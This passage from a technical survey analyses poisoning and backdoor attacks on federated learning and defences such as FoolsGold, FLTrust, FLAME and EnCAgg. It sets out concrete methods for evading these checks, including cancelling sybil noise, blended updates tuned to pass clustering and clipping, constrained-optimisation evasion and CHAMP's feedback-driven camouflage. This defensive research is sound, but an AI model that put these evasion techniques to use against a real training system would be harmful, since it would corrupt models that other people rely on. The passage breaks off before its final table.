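BAPerturb broke DnC, which had withstood Min-Max and Min-Sum fairly well. With DnC as the defence, BAPerturb produced an error of 49% on MNIST and 43% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with about 4% and 12% for either of the other attacks. But it was much weaker than Min-Max against Multi-Krum, and it did little against FLAME or RoseAgg, a 2024 defence against colluding clients.

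These figures are hard to compare with earlier results because Zhao and colleagues assume that less than half of the clients were malicious but do not state the share. Similar attacks also sometimes had very different effects. Min-Max and Min-Sum differ only in how they limit $\gamma$, yet one left an error of 11% against the median and the other left 75%. Variation between training runs may partly explain such gaps.

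## FoolsGold and clients that are too alike

In most of the attacks described so far, the malicious clients send identical or nearly identical updates, which helps them get past Krum. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) introduced FoolsGold, which treats such similarity as the sign of an attack. Sybils share one goal, so over the course of training their updates should point in more similar directions than those of honest clients, whose data differ.

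Krum and the trimmed mean assume a limit on the number of malicious clients, but an attacker who can open accounts freely can exceed it. Fung and colleagues show this with ten honest clients, each holding a single MNIST digit, and sybils, which are accounts the attacker controls, holding 1s labelled as 7s. Under plain averaging, the model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one sybil and 96.2% with two. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Only one honest client held any 1s, so two sybils were enough to outweigh it. FoolsGold needs no limit on the number of sybils, but for each class it needs at least one honest client with correct data.

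### From update histories to weights

In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. Add up all the updates each client has sent so far. The sum $H_i$ is the client's history.
2. Compute the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of histories, and let $s_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client.
3. Wherever $s_j > s_i$, multiply $c_{ij}$ by $s_i/s_j$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
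4. Set $\alpha_i = 1-\max_j c_{ij}$, then divide every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one, so that at least one client has the value 1.
5. Compute the final weight $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right)$, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

The server multiplies each client's update by its weight before adding it to the model. In the experiments $\kappa$ was 1, which gives no weight to clients with $\alpha_i$ below about 0.38 and full weight to those above about 0.62.

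Pardoning protects an honest client that resembles a sybil. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, an honest client A has a similarity of 0.5 to both, and another honest client B has 0.1 to everyone. The sybils resemble each other more than they resemble A, so the server reduces A's similarity to them from 0.5 to $0.5\times0.5/0.95\approx0.26$. A and B then receive full weight, and the sybils receive none. Without pardoning, A's weight would be about 0.72.

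The last step matters when there are many sybils. The largest test had 990 sybils and ten honest clients. Even a weight of 0.01 for each sybil would have given the sybils almost as much total weight as the honest clients. FoolsGold stopped this attack, but the attack succeeded when Fung and colleagues removed step 5.

In a test of every pair of digits with five sybils, the highest attack success rate against FoolsGold was 2%. Multi-Krum failed once sybils made up more than about a third of the clients, even though the server knew their exact number. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, reproduced FoolsGold's advantage over plain averaging on CIFAR-10. They also note that the number of comparisons it makes grows with the square of the number of clients.

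### Noise that cancels

Making the sybils' training data more varied did little to help the attack. When Fung and colleagues mixed in correctly labelled examples, the average attack success rate never exceeded 0.3%. Training on one example at a time makes updates much noisier, but raised the success rate only to 4.76%, on a dataset of Amazon reviews. An attacker who wants the sybils to look different therefore has to edit their updates directly.

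Let $v$ be the poisoned update, and let $u$ be a noise vector at a right angle to it. One sybil sends $v+u$ and the other sends $v-u$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(v+u,\,v-u)=\frac{\|v\|^2-\|u\|^2}{\|v\|^2+\|u\|^2}$$

The cosine similarity between the two sybils' updates is 0 when $u$ and $v$ have the same length and $-0.6$ when $u$ is twice as long. In both cases the updates add up to $2v$, so the noise doesn't weaken the attack as long as the server gives both sybils the same weight. If at least one other client has a similarity of zero to everyone, noise about two thirds as long as $v$ is enough to give the sybils full weight.

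An attacker with more sybils can give each pair its own noise vector, orthogonal to the other pairs' noise. Sybils from different pairs still share $v$, so their cosine is $\|v\|^2/(\|v\|^2+\|u\|^2)$, which is 0.5 when $v$ and $u$ have equal length. To receive full weight, the sybils need noise about 1.3 times as long as $v$.

Comparing update histories catches this attack only if the attacker changes the noise between rounds. If the attacker picks new random noise of the same length as $v$ every round, the poison adds up while the noise partly cancels, so after 100 rounds the sybils' histories have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. If each sybil repeats the same noise every round, the similarity stays at 0.

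Fung and colleagues counter the attack by giving more weight in the cosine similarity to parameters that matter more to the model. They measure importance by the size of each parameter in the model's output layer. On MNIST, many parameters belong to pixels that are almost always black, so an attacker can change them without affecting the model's predictions. When the server compared all parameters, the attack succeeded. When it compared only the most important ones, fewer than 10% of the total, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. At 1%, accuracy began to suffer because honest clients also looked alike. Weighting every parameter by its importance worked about as well as the best cut-off.

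This defence works if the noise $u$ is in unimportant parameters. But $u$ cancels in the sum wherever the attacker puts it, so the attacker could also spread it over the important ones.

### Withholding the poison

Fung and colleagues also designed an attack on the update history. Before each round, the sybils compute how similar their histories are to each other. A sybil sends only noise if its highest similarity to another sybil is above a threshold $M$, and otherwise sends the poisoned update. Lowering $M$ makes detection less likely, but the sybils send the poisoned update less often. If each sybil can send it in only a quarter of rounds, the attacker needs four sybils to match one honest client that takes part in every round.

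In the MNIST experiment, two sybils attacked a server that weighted parameters by importance. FoolsGold detected and removed the attack whenever $M$ was above 0.27. At $M=0.01$, Fung and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need at least ten sybils for each honest client that holds data of the targeted class. This estimate may be too low, because it is based on how often two sybils could send poison, whereas each sybil in a group of ten must stay dissimilar to nine others.

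Fung and colleagues argue that the attacker would struggle to choose $M$ and the number of sybils without knowing how many honest clients there are or what data they hold. But FoolsGold was designed for attackers who can easily create identities, and they could create ten sybils per opponent. In a later version, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold does not defend well against coordinated attacks such as these two. In the 2018 version, they suggest comparing random subsets of the parameters or of past updates, so that sybils cannot predict their own scores.

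### Lone attackers and honest clients who agree

FoolsGold performed worst against a single attacker, which has no partner to resemble. In a test on network-intrusion data, the server reduced the weight of an honest client that resembled the only attacker. Pardoning cannot help if the two are each other's closest match, because $s_i$ and $s_j$ are then equal. When one client tried to plant a backdoor that made the model classify marked digits as 7s, the attack failed, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model rarely recognised real 7s.

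Sybils can evade FoolsGold in decentralised learning, where there is no server and each client combines its model only with its neighbours' models. If each honest client has at most one sybil neighbour, it never has two sybils to compare. Werthenbach and Pouwelse built a variant called SybilWall, in which clients also pass on the histories of more distant clients. Attackers with fewer sybils had more success against it.

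Honest clients with nearly identical data cause the opposite problem, because they may look like sybils. Fung and colleagues varied how much the data of ten honest clients and five sybils overlapped, from one class per client to the same mix of classes for everyone. The attack success rate never rose above about 1%. Random sampling kept the honest clients' updates different enough to tell them apart from the sybils, whose updates remained similar because they shared mislabelled data.

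However, their main experiments compared only the current round's updates, not the histories. A history averages out random differences between honest clients as well as between sybils. Suppose a tenth of the squared length of an honest update comes from a direction that all honest clients share, and the rest is independent noise. Two such updates have a cosine of about 0.1, but if the shared direction stays the same, the cosine between the clients' histories is about 0.92 after 100 rounds.

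FoolsGold can still work in this case because step 4 divides every client's $\alpha$ by the largest one. If honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 and sybils 0.99, their initial values of $\alpha$ are 0.1 and 0.01. Step 4 changes these to 1 and 0.1, so the honest clients receive full weight and the sybils none. But if the sybils add enough noise to reduce their similarity to 0.5, their initial $\alpha$ is 0.5. Step 4 then raises the sybils to 1 and the honest clients to only 0.2, so the sybils receive full weight and the honest clients none.

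*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports this reversal in an experiment that measures performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every positive case above every negative one. FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.888 even when identical sybils made up 60% of clients, compared with 0.889 without an attack. When the sybils added noise, FoolsGold reduced the weight of the honest clients instead. The noisy attack did not affect the other robust rules as long as the sybils were a minority.

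### Facing both tests at once

Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with a distance test such as Multi-Krum, which can catch a lone attacker. They ran two simultaneous attacks on MNIST. In one, five sybils trained on mislabelled data, and in the other, a single client sent an update pointing directly toward the poisoned model. FoolsGold alone missed the single client, and Multi-Krum alone, configured for one attacker, failed to stop the sybils. Combining the two methods stopped both attacks.

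Neither group of attackers tried to pass both tests. Sending identical updates helps an attack against Krum but makes it fail against FoolsGold. If honest updates are noisy, however, attackers can pass both tests.

In the earlier million-parameter example, the noise in each honest update has a length of about 10. If we ignore the small component they share, honest updates are about 14.1 apart and nearly at right angles. Suppose the sybils work in pairs, with one sending $v+u$ and the other $v-u$, where $v$ has length 5 and $u$ is noise of length 7 at right angles to the noise of every other pair. The table compares them with honest clients in a single round.

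| Pair of clients | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest clients | 14.1 | 0 |
| Sybil and honest client | 13.2 | 0 |
| Sybils in the same pair | 14.0 | −0.32 |
| Sybils in different pairs | 9.9 | 0.34 |

No sybil is farther from another client than two honest clients are from each other, and FoolsGold gives all the sybils full weight. Their average is $v$, which can shift every parameter by half a standard deviation. Together, the two tests still limit the size of $v$, but the attacker can evade both at once.

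### XFED: attackers who never communicate

Sybils that add cancelling noise have to coordinate. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) investigated whether compromised clients can attack without communicating. They consider malware that infects many phones and runs separately on each, with no central server directing it. Each infected client knows only its own data and the shared models it has received, and does not know the aggregation rule.

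The client first trains normally to obtain an honest update $g$, then sends

$$g'=g-\mu\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

To choose $\mu$, the attack records how much each parameter of the shared model changed in each of the last eight rounds. For each parameter, it adds four times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of the changes from their median) to the median change. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. This assumes that the server's own steps show roughly how large an update it will accept. A second version, which moves every parameter by the same amount against its sign, was usually weaker.

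If $\mu$ is larger than $\|g\|$, this formula reverses the client's own honest update. Two attackers then have the same cosine similarity as they would as honest clients, so FoolsGold has no unusual similarity to detect. However, Mouri and colleagues sometimes define $g$ as the client's whole trained model instead of its update. Under that definition, all attackers pull the parameters towards zero and should look more alike.

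They tested plain averaging and nine defences, including FoolsGold, on six datasets with 20% of clients malicious. Among these defences, clipped clustering shortens long updates and keeps the larger of two clusters, SignGuard groups updates by their shares of positive and negative values, and FreqFed analyses frequency patterns in the updates. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on three datasets. Purchase-100 contains customers' shopping records.

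| Aggregation rule | Purchase-100 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.5 | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 36.3 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.4 | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.5 | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| Clipped clustering | 68.9 | 80.1 | 63.2 |
| SignGuard | 68.0 | 81.2 | 28.4 |
| FreqFed | 68.3 | 80.9 | 29.9 |
| FLAME | 52.9 | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| FoolsGold | 56.0 | 36.1 | 53.6 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 7.4 | 8.8 |

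FoolsGold did much better against Min-Max, in which all the attackers send the same update, than against XFED. Under Min-Max, FoolsGold lost only 4.5 points on Purchase-100, 3.6 on MNIST and 11.5 on CIFAR-10. We would expect this difference if XFED's attackers were less alike.

In the other six setups, XFED lowered accuracy under FoolsGold by only 4.7 to 10.6 points. One of these also used Purchase-100, but with 10,000 clients, of which the server picked 1% each round. On MNIST, FoolsGold did poorly with few attackers, improved as their number grew, and then worsened again.

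With XFED, an attacker doesn't need to coordinate infected devices but still has to infect them. Mouri and colleagues report that 5% of clients was enough to break FoolsGold and four other defences on MNIST. In a system with a million clients, that would be 50,000 devices.

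## FLTrust and FLAME, which compare directions

FLTrust lost less accuracy to XFED than any other defence in the last table, and it was the only one in which the server had independent evidence of what a good update looks like. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue in *FLTrust* that earlier rules fail because the server has no trusted starting point and must treat every client as possibly malicious. Their server collects a small clean dataset, usually of 100 examples, and trains on it every round as a client would. FLAME, a 2022 defence, also compares update directions, but only between clients.

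### How FLTrust weighs an update

Let $g_0$ be the update the server computes from its own data. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity $c_i$ between each client's update and $g_0$. The client's trust score is $c_i$, or zero if $c_i$ is negative.
2. Rescale every update to the length of $g_0$.
3. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by trust.

The result is

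$$A=\frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0,c_j)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,c_i)\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

Suppose the server's update is $(1,0)$ and two honest clients send $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.8,-0.6)$. One attacker sends $(-10,1)$, which points backwards and gets a trust score of zero. Another sends $(5,5)$, which the server shortens to $(0.71,0.71)$ and gives a trust score of 0.71, compared with 0.8 for each honest client. The weighted average is about $(0.77,0.22)$, so the second attacker has turned the step by about 16 degrees. A longer update in the same direction would have had the same effect, because the server would have shortened it to the same vector.

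The server also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to be honest, so lengthening them reduces the attackers' influence.

The FLTrust paper tested removing parts of the rule on MNIST with heterogeneous data. Without rescaling, an attacker that sent greatly enlarged backdoor updates raised the error rate from 0.05 to 0.94. When the server kept negative scores, the error rate was 0.28 even without an attack. Multiplying an update by its negative score turns it back toward the server's update, so the higher error probably comes from dividing by the sum of the scores, which can then be close to zero or negative. Training on the server's 100 examples alone gave an error rate of 0.21, so the server still needs the clients' updates.

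### How far an accepted update can push

After rescaling, every update has the same length, which we can call 1. An update at an angle $t$ to $g_0$ has weight $\cos t$. Before the division by total trust, it therefore adds $\cos^2 t$ in the server's direction and

$$\cos t\,\sin t=\tfrac12\sin 2t$$

at a right angle to it. The sideways push is zero at 0 degrees, where the update agrees with the server, and zero again at 90 degrees, where it has no weight. It peaks at 45 degrees with a value of 0.5. The division shrinks or stretches the whole result without turning it. If 80 honest clients agree exactly with the server and 20 attackers all push sideways at 45 degrees, the result turns by 6.3 degrees.

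No accepted update can push against $g_0$ itself. If $g_0$ pointed exactly where the honest clients want to go, attackers could slow training and push it off course but never reverse it. In practice the two directions differ by some angle $\varphi$. An attacker who knows both can place its update on the far side of $g_0$, at an angle $t$ from it and $t+\varphi$ from the honest direction. Its push along the honest direction is then $\cos t\cos(t+\varphi)$, which is most harmful at $t=90^\circ-\varphi/2$:

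$$-\sin^2(\varphi/2)$$

An honest client whose update points exactly in the honest direction contributes $+\cos\varphi$. Canceling one such client would take about 130 attackers at $\varphi=10^\circ$, 13 at $\varphi=30^\circ$, and two at $\varphi=60^\circ$.

These ratios overstate FLTrust's robustness because they assume that honest clients' updates all agree. Suppose instead that every update, including the server's, contains random noise three times as long as the part they share. The server's update is then about 72 degrees from the true direction, and an honest client's trust score is only about 0.1. Nine attackers among 100 clients could cancel the honest clients' progress on average if they knew $g_0$ and the true direction. But the server never sends $g_0$ to the clients, so most attackers would have to guess it.

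The server's data must therefore be representative enough and large enough to keep $\varphi$ small. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the final error for any number of attackers, assuming a strongly convex loss and server data from the same distribution as the clients'. Their proof relies on the distance between the server's result and the true gradient being at most three times the error in $g_0$ plus twice the length of the true gradient. Even with a perfect $g_0$, this limit allows a result that points directly opposite the true gradient, so the geometry explains FLTrust's strength better than the bound does.

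### The adaptive attack in the FLTrust paper

Cao and colleagues adapted the directed-deviation goal of Fang and colleagues, which pushes each parameter against the way it would otherwise move. Since FLTrust ignores length, the attacker only has to choose directions. It starts with the updates that Fang and colleagues built for the trimmed mean and improves them one at a time. For each malicious direction $e$, it draws a random vector $u$, measures how much a small step along $u$ changes the damage $h$, and uses

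$$\frac{h(e+\gamma u)-h(e)}{\gamma}\,u$$

as an estimate of the gradient. It then takes a step that way and rescales $e$ to length 1. The attacker knows every client's update and the server's.

The table gives error rates when 20% of clients are malicious and the server holds 100 examples. Most tasks had 100 clients, but CH-MNIST had 40, and the activity task used phone-sensor data from 30 people.

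| Dataset | Mean, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, Fang attack on trimmed mean | FLTrust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same distribution | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, heterogeneous | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Human activity | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

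FLTrust's error under attack was never more than 0.04 above that of the unattacked mean. The backdoor attack with enlarged updates succeeded on at most 3% of triggered inputs. Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust's error stayed close to that of the unattacked mean on every task with about 40% of clients malicious, and on three tasks with about 60%.

But the last two columns are identical, so to two decimal places the adaptive attack did no more damage than the updates it started from. It tried only 100 random directions for each malicious update, in networks that can have more than 100,000 parameters, so it searched very little of the space. The result is weak evidence that no better attack exists, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger ones may. The pill attack of Guo and colleagues later did far more damage to FLTrust on CIFAR-10.

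In one variant of FLTrust, the server included its own update in the average with a trust score of 1, and the adaptive attack raised the error on heterogeneous MNIST to 0.94. This is puzzling because adding an honest update should make the attack harder. Cao and colleagues attribute the variant's weaker results to the server's small dataset, but that hardly explains such a high error.

### When the server's data is biased

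In those tests, the server's examples were a random sample of the clients' clean data, which is the best case. Cao and colleagues then drew a growing share of the examples from a single class. A share of 10% is unbiased for these three datasets.

| Dataset and attack | 10% from one class | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, heterogeneous, no attack | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, heterogeneous, adaptive attack | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
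| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adaptive attack | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

FLTrust tolerates moderate bias in the provider's dataset but fails abruptly as the bias grows. On Fashion-MNIST with 60% of the dataset's examples from one class, the error was 0.15 without an attack and 0.90 with one. A provider that tested its dataset without an attack would notice only a small loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the geometry, since a biased dataset turns $g_0$ away from the honest direction, which does little harm until an attacker exploits the difference between the two.

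The data must also be free of poison. Cao and colleagues suggest having employees produce it, as Google did for Gboard by asking its staff to type with the keyboard. This works for typing or digit recognition but is harder when clients hold data that the provider cannot imitate, which is often the reason for using federated learning.

### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues introduced FLAME in 2022 as a defence against backdoors that needs no server data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking State-of-the-Art Poisoning Defenses to Federated Learning*, set out its steps:

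1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Group the updates with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and decides for itself how many groups there are. A group must contain more than half of the clients, and the server discards everything outside it.
2. Find the median length of all the updates and shorten any longer update to that length.
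3. Average the remaining updates and add random noise to every parameter of the model.

The clustering removes updates with an unusual direction, and the minimum cluster size stops a minority of attackers from forming an accepted group. Clipping limits what an attacker can gain by enlarging an update that passes the clustering. The noise is meant to blur whatever remains of a backdoor, but it also harms ordinary accuracy, so FLAME relies on clustering and clipping to keep the necessary amount small.

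In their text, Yang and colleagues describe clipping as the first step, but their algorithm clusters first. The order does not affect which updates pass, because shortening a vector does not change its cosine with any other vector.

FLAME's angular test is less effective when honest updates are noisy. In the earlier million-parameter example, honest updates have length about 10 and are almost at right angles to one another. A poisoned update unrelated to them is also almost at a right angle to each, so its direction does not make it stand out. If 20 of 100 clients send the same poisoned update at the median length and all 100 updates pass, the average moves by 2 in the attackers' direction, while the noise from the honest clients has length only about 0.9.

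### Passing a filter, a clip or both

Yang and colleagues observe that many recent defences either filter updates, clip them or do both. An attacker therefore needs an update that stays within the filter's range and the clip's length. They attack five rules:

- FLAME, which filters and clips.
- Minimum-diameter averaging with momentum, which Farhadkhani and colleagues studied. The server keeps the $n-f$ momentums whose two most distant members are closest together.
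- FLDetector, which predicts each client's update from its previous one and the change in the shared model, then filters out the clients that deviate most from their predictions.
- Centred clipping.
- Centred clipping with bucketing.

Against the first three, the attacker wants to plant a backdoor. It starts with a poisoned update $g^p$ from the model-replacement attack and an average of honest updates $g^b$, which it can estimate from its own clean data. It then blends the two:

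$$g^u=g^p+\gamma\,(g^b-g^p)$$

The blend ranges from the poisoned update at $\gamma=0$ to the honest average at $\gamma=1$. The attacker looks for the smallest $\gamma$ that passes the defense. Min-Max works in the opposite direction, starting from the honest average and moving away from it.

To attack FLAME, the attacker first shortens $g^p$ so that the server will not clip it. The attacker then rescales each blend to that length, so that changing $\gamma$ only rotates the update. The attacker accepts a blend if its cosine distance from every honest update is at most the largest cosine distance between any two honest updates.

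For example, let three honest updates of length 1 point at $-30$, 0 and 30 degrees, and let the poison point at 90 degrees. The two outer honest updates are 60 degrees apart, while the poison is 120 degrees from the one at $-30$. The attacker must therefore rotate its update to 30 degrees, which takes $\gamma\approx0.66$. The rotated update points in the same direction as one of the honest updates, but its component in the poisoned direction is still half its length.

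HDBSCAN may still reject an update that passes this test, because it clusters updates by density and the test measures only the largest distance. The evidence for the attack is therefore experimental. The table gives attack success rates against FLAME, in per cent. The distributed backdoor attack, which splits a trigger among the malicious clients, is a baseline. The tailored attack requires knowledge of FLAME and the honest updates. The general attack does not require this knowledge and uses Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance.

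| Dataset | Malicious clients | Distributed backdoor | Tailored attack | General attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2% | 2 | 61 | 43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 1 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 3 | 65 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 18 | 79 | 54 |
| FEMNIST | 2% | 20 | 64 | 51 |
| FEMNIST | 10% | 31 | 92 | 82 |

Under the new attacks, clean accuracy stayed within four points of the unattacked model's. The baseline attack was not designed to evade FLAME, so the comparison mainly shows how much testing against a non-adaptive attack can overestimate a defence's robustness.

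Minimum-diameter averaging was harder to defeat. On Fashion-MNIST, the tailored attack succeeded on 1% of triggered inputs when 10% of clients were malicious and on 99% when 20% were. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 67% with only 10% malicious. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, also varies the momentum. With 20% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, longer averaging reduced the success rate from 91% without momentum to 71% at $\beta=0.99$.

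FLDetector did badly even against the general attack. With 5% of clients malicious, the attack succeeded on 86% of triggered images on Fashion-MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 rate rose to 72% when 10% of clients were malicious. Malicious clients' updates deviated from their predicted values about as much as honest clients' updates did, so the server could not use the deviations to tell the two groups apart.

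To lower accuracy under centred clipping, the attacker sends $g^b-\gamma\,\text{sign}(g^b)$ with the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the update within the clipping length $\tau$. The next table gives accuracy (%) without an attack and with 20% of clients malicious, when the attacker knows $\tau$ and the honest updates.

| Clipping length $\tau$ | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
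|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 79 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 84 | 73 | 40 | 32 |
| 10 | 84 | 40 | 66 | 11 |

A strict limit on update length protected the model on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the same limit left the model barely better than guessing, even without an attack.

Attackers could do more damage by exceeding the limit on update length than by staying within it. On Fashion-MNIST with a limit of $\tau=10$, attackers who built updates for a limit of 1,000 reduced accuracy to 10%, compared with 40% for those who respected the real limit. The harmful part makes up almost all of a very long update, and clipping preserves that proportion because it shortens the update without changing its direction.

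In the algorithm that Yang and colleagues print, the server shortens each update towards zero instead of towards the previous round's result, and clients send no momentums. Because the algorithm lacks these two sources of memory, these experiments show that plain clipping is weak but leave full centred clipping largely untested.

### Turning a defence's metrics into constraints

Yang and colleagues edit an update after training. Krauß and colleagues build evasion into the training itself with AutoAdapt, the optimiser that replaces the hand-picked weight $\alpha$ between the task loss and the evasion loss. They treat an attack as a constrained optimisation problem. The attacker minimises its loss on clean and triggered inputs, subject to a condition $h_j\le0$ for every limit the defence sets. If a server accepts cosines from 0.2 to 0.6 and lengths up to 10, the attacker has three conditions:

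$$0.2-c\le0,\qquad c-0.6\le0,\qquad \|g'\|-10\le0$$

Dividing the usual combined loss by $\alpha$ turns it into the task loss plus $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the evasion loss. With $\alpha=0.2$, the evasion loss has a weight of 4 throughout training. Krauß and colleagues point out that this is a single pass of the textbook penalty method, which is meant to raise the weight repeatedly until the solution satisfies the constraints. But very large weights make training unstable, because a tiny change in the update causes a huge change in the loss.

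The augmented Lagrangian method avoids this by giving each condition a second weight, called a multiplier, which grows for as long as the solution breaks that condition. In its standard form, the update after each pass is

$$\mu_j\leftarrow\max(0,\ \mu_j+\rho\,h_j)$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary penalty weight. Suppose an attack works best when its update lies at distance $x=3$ from the honest average, with loss $(x-3)^2$, but the server accepts only $x\le1$. Adding a fixed penalty of $(x-1)^2$ gives $x=2$, which the server rejects. The augmented Lagrangian with $\rho=2$ also starts at 2, but then its multiplier rises from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5, and the solution moves to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. The excess halves each time without any increase in $\rho$.

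Krauß and colleagues offer this as a better basis for defining an adaptive attacker. Their attacker knows the server's code and the details of its defences, controls several clients but never a majority, and looks for the best attack that satisfies all the conditions together. To withstand such an attacker, a defence has to ensure that no update can both carry the backdoor and look normal on every metric.

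They report that AutoAdapt evaded a selection of defences and made testing up to 15 times faster. The speedup comes from dropping the search for $\alpha$, so it reflects convenience for the tester more than damage to the model. The method also needs conditions that training can follow smoothly, such as a cosine range. Because HDBSCAN's decision to admit or reject an update isn't smooth, an attack on FLAME has to use a range of distances instead. A failed attack is inconclusive, since training a neural network under constraints can miss a solution that exists.

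### EnCAgg

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, try to repair a weakness of clustering defences: honest clients with unusual data may lie outside every cluster, while attackers who send similar updates may form a dense one. They assume that the server knows at least two clients to be honest. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the two directions along which the clients' updates vary most, and project every update onto the plane they span.
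2. Use the distance between two known honest clients to set the radius for density-based clustering.
3. Identify the honest cluster with the help of the known clients. Keep its members and, for the moment, the isolated points.
4. Train a small generator to produce artificial points along the edge of the honest cluster. These act as bridges to honest outliers nearby.
5. Cluster again, discard the artificial points, and average the original updates of the real clients in the honest cluster.

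The server does not need to know the number of attackers, which can change from round to round. The known clients serve as the reference in place of FLTrust's dataset, which suits a provider that has reliable partners but no data. If one of these clients turns malicious, the server no longer has a reliable reference.

Zhang and colleagues expect malicious updates to differ more from honest updates than honest updates differ from each other. Min-Max and the attacks of Yang and colleagues are designed to make this false. Zhang and colleagues' threat model also assumes that attackers do not know the aggregation rule, although knowing it is an adaptive attacker's main advantage.

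An attacker who knew the rule could try to stay out of the plane. Anyone who can see or estimate the honest updates can simulate the projection with a standard calculation. The attacker then needs a harmful direction in which its shift creates less variance than the honest updates have in either of their two most variable directions. In the million-parameter example, random noise gives 100 honest clients a variance of about 1 in each of many directions. Twenty attackers among 100 clients who send identical, noise-free updates at a distance $\ell$ from the honest average add a variance of $0.2\times0.8\times\ell^2$. This stays below 1 as long as $\ell$ is under 2.5, so the attackers can move the average by up to 0.5 in a direction the server never examines. That is a quarter of the shift calculated for FLAME in the same example. With heterogeneous data, honest updates vary more in their top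 two directions, so the hidden shift can be larger.

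## Attacks that learn from feedback or persist over many rounds

A hidden shift like the one that could get past EnCAgg does little harm in a single round, but attackers can repeat it in every round. The server has to send out the new shared model before clients can train again, so attackers can examine that model to estimate whether the server used their last update, even without knowing the aggregation rule. Chameleon Poisoning (CHAMP) uses this feedback to adjust a backdoor attack, while PoisonedFL uses it to keep pushing the model in one direction for thousands of rounds.

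### CHAMP: testing the shared model for a backdoor

McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, based CHAMP on membership inference, a technique for working out from a model's outputs whether it trained on particular examples. Here the examples are the attacker's own triggered images. In each round, the malicious client takes these steps:

1. Split its data into six parts. In three of them, poison 30%, 20% and 10% of the images from the class it wants the model to get wrong. Leave the other three clean.
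2. Train a reference model on each part.
3. Run triggered images through all six models, and train a simple classifier to tell the poisoned models' outputs from the clean models' outputs.
4. Run triggered images through the new shared model. Let $v_t$ be the share of outputs that the classifier labels as poisoned.

The client then trains its next update with the loss

$$\text{Loss}_t=\text{Loss}_{\text{backdoor}}+\alpha_t\,\text{Loss}_{\text{camouflage}},\qquad \alpha_t=1-\bar v_t$$

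where $\bar v_t$ is the average of $v$ over the last few rounds. The camouflage term measures how far the client's model has moved from the shared model it received. If $\bar v_t$ is 0.2, the attack is probably not getting through, and camouflage gets a weight of 0.8. If $\bar v_t$ rises to 0.9, the weight falls to 0.1 and the client concentrates on the backdoor. Unlike AutoAdapt, CHAMP doesn't need to know the limits that the defence sets.

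The client could instead measure its attack success rate on the shared model. McGaughey and colleagues tried this and found that the success rate stayed low even after the server began accepting updates, so the client kept too much camouflage. The classifier detected traces of the backdoor earlier. However, $v_t$ indicates whether the model contains a backdoor, not whether the server accepted the latest update, so a backdoor from earlier rounds could keep $v_t$ high for a while after the server starts rejecting the client's updates.

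### How well CHAMP worked

McGaughey and colleagues trained with ten clients whose data came from the same distribution. One client was malicious in every round. The trigger was a white 3×3-pixel square. They compared three measures for the camouflage term: Euclidean distance, cosine similarity, and Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Ordinary" means a backdoor attack without camouflage. The Fashion-MNIST figures for CHAMP use the best measure for each rule. AlignIns filters updates by direction, and the robust learning rate gives less weight to updates that disagree with the others.

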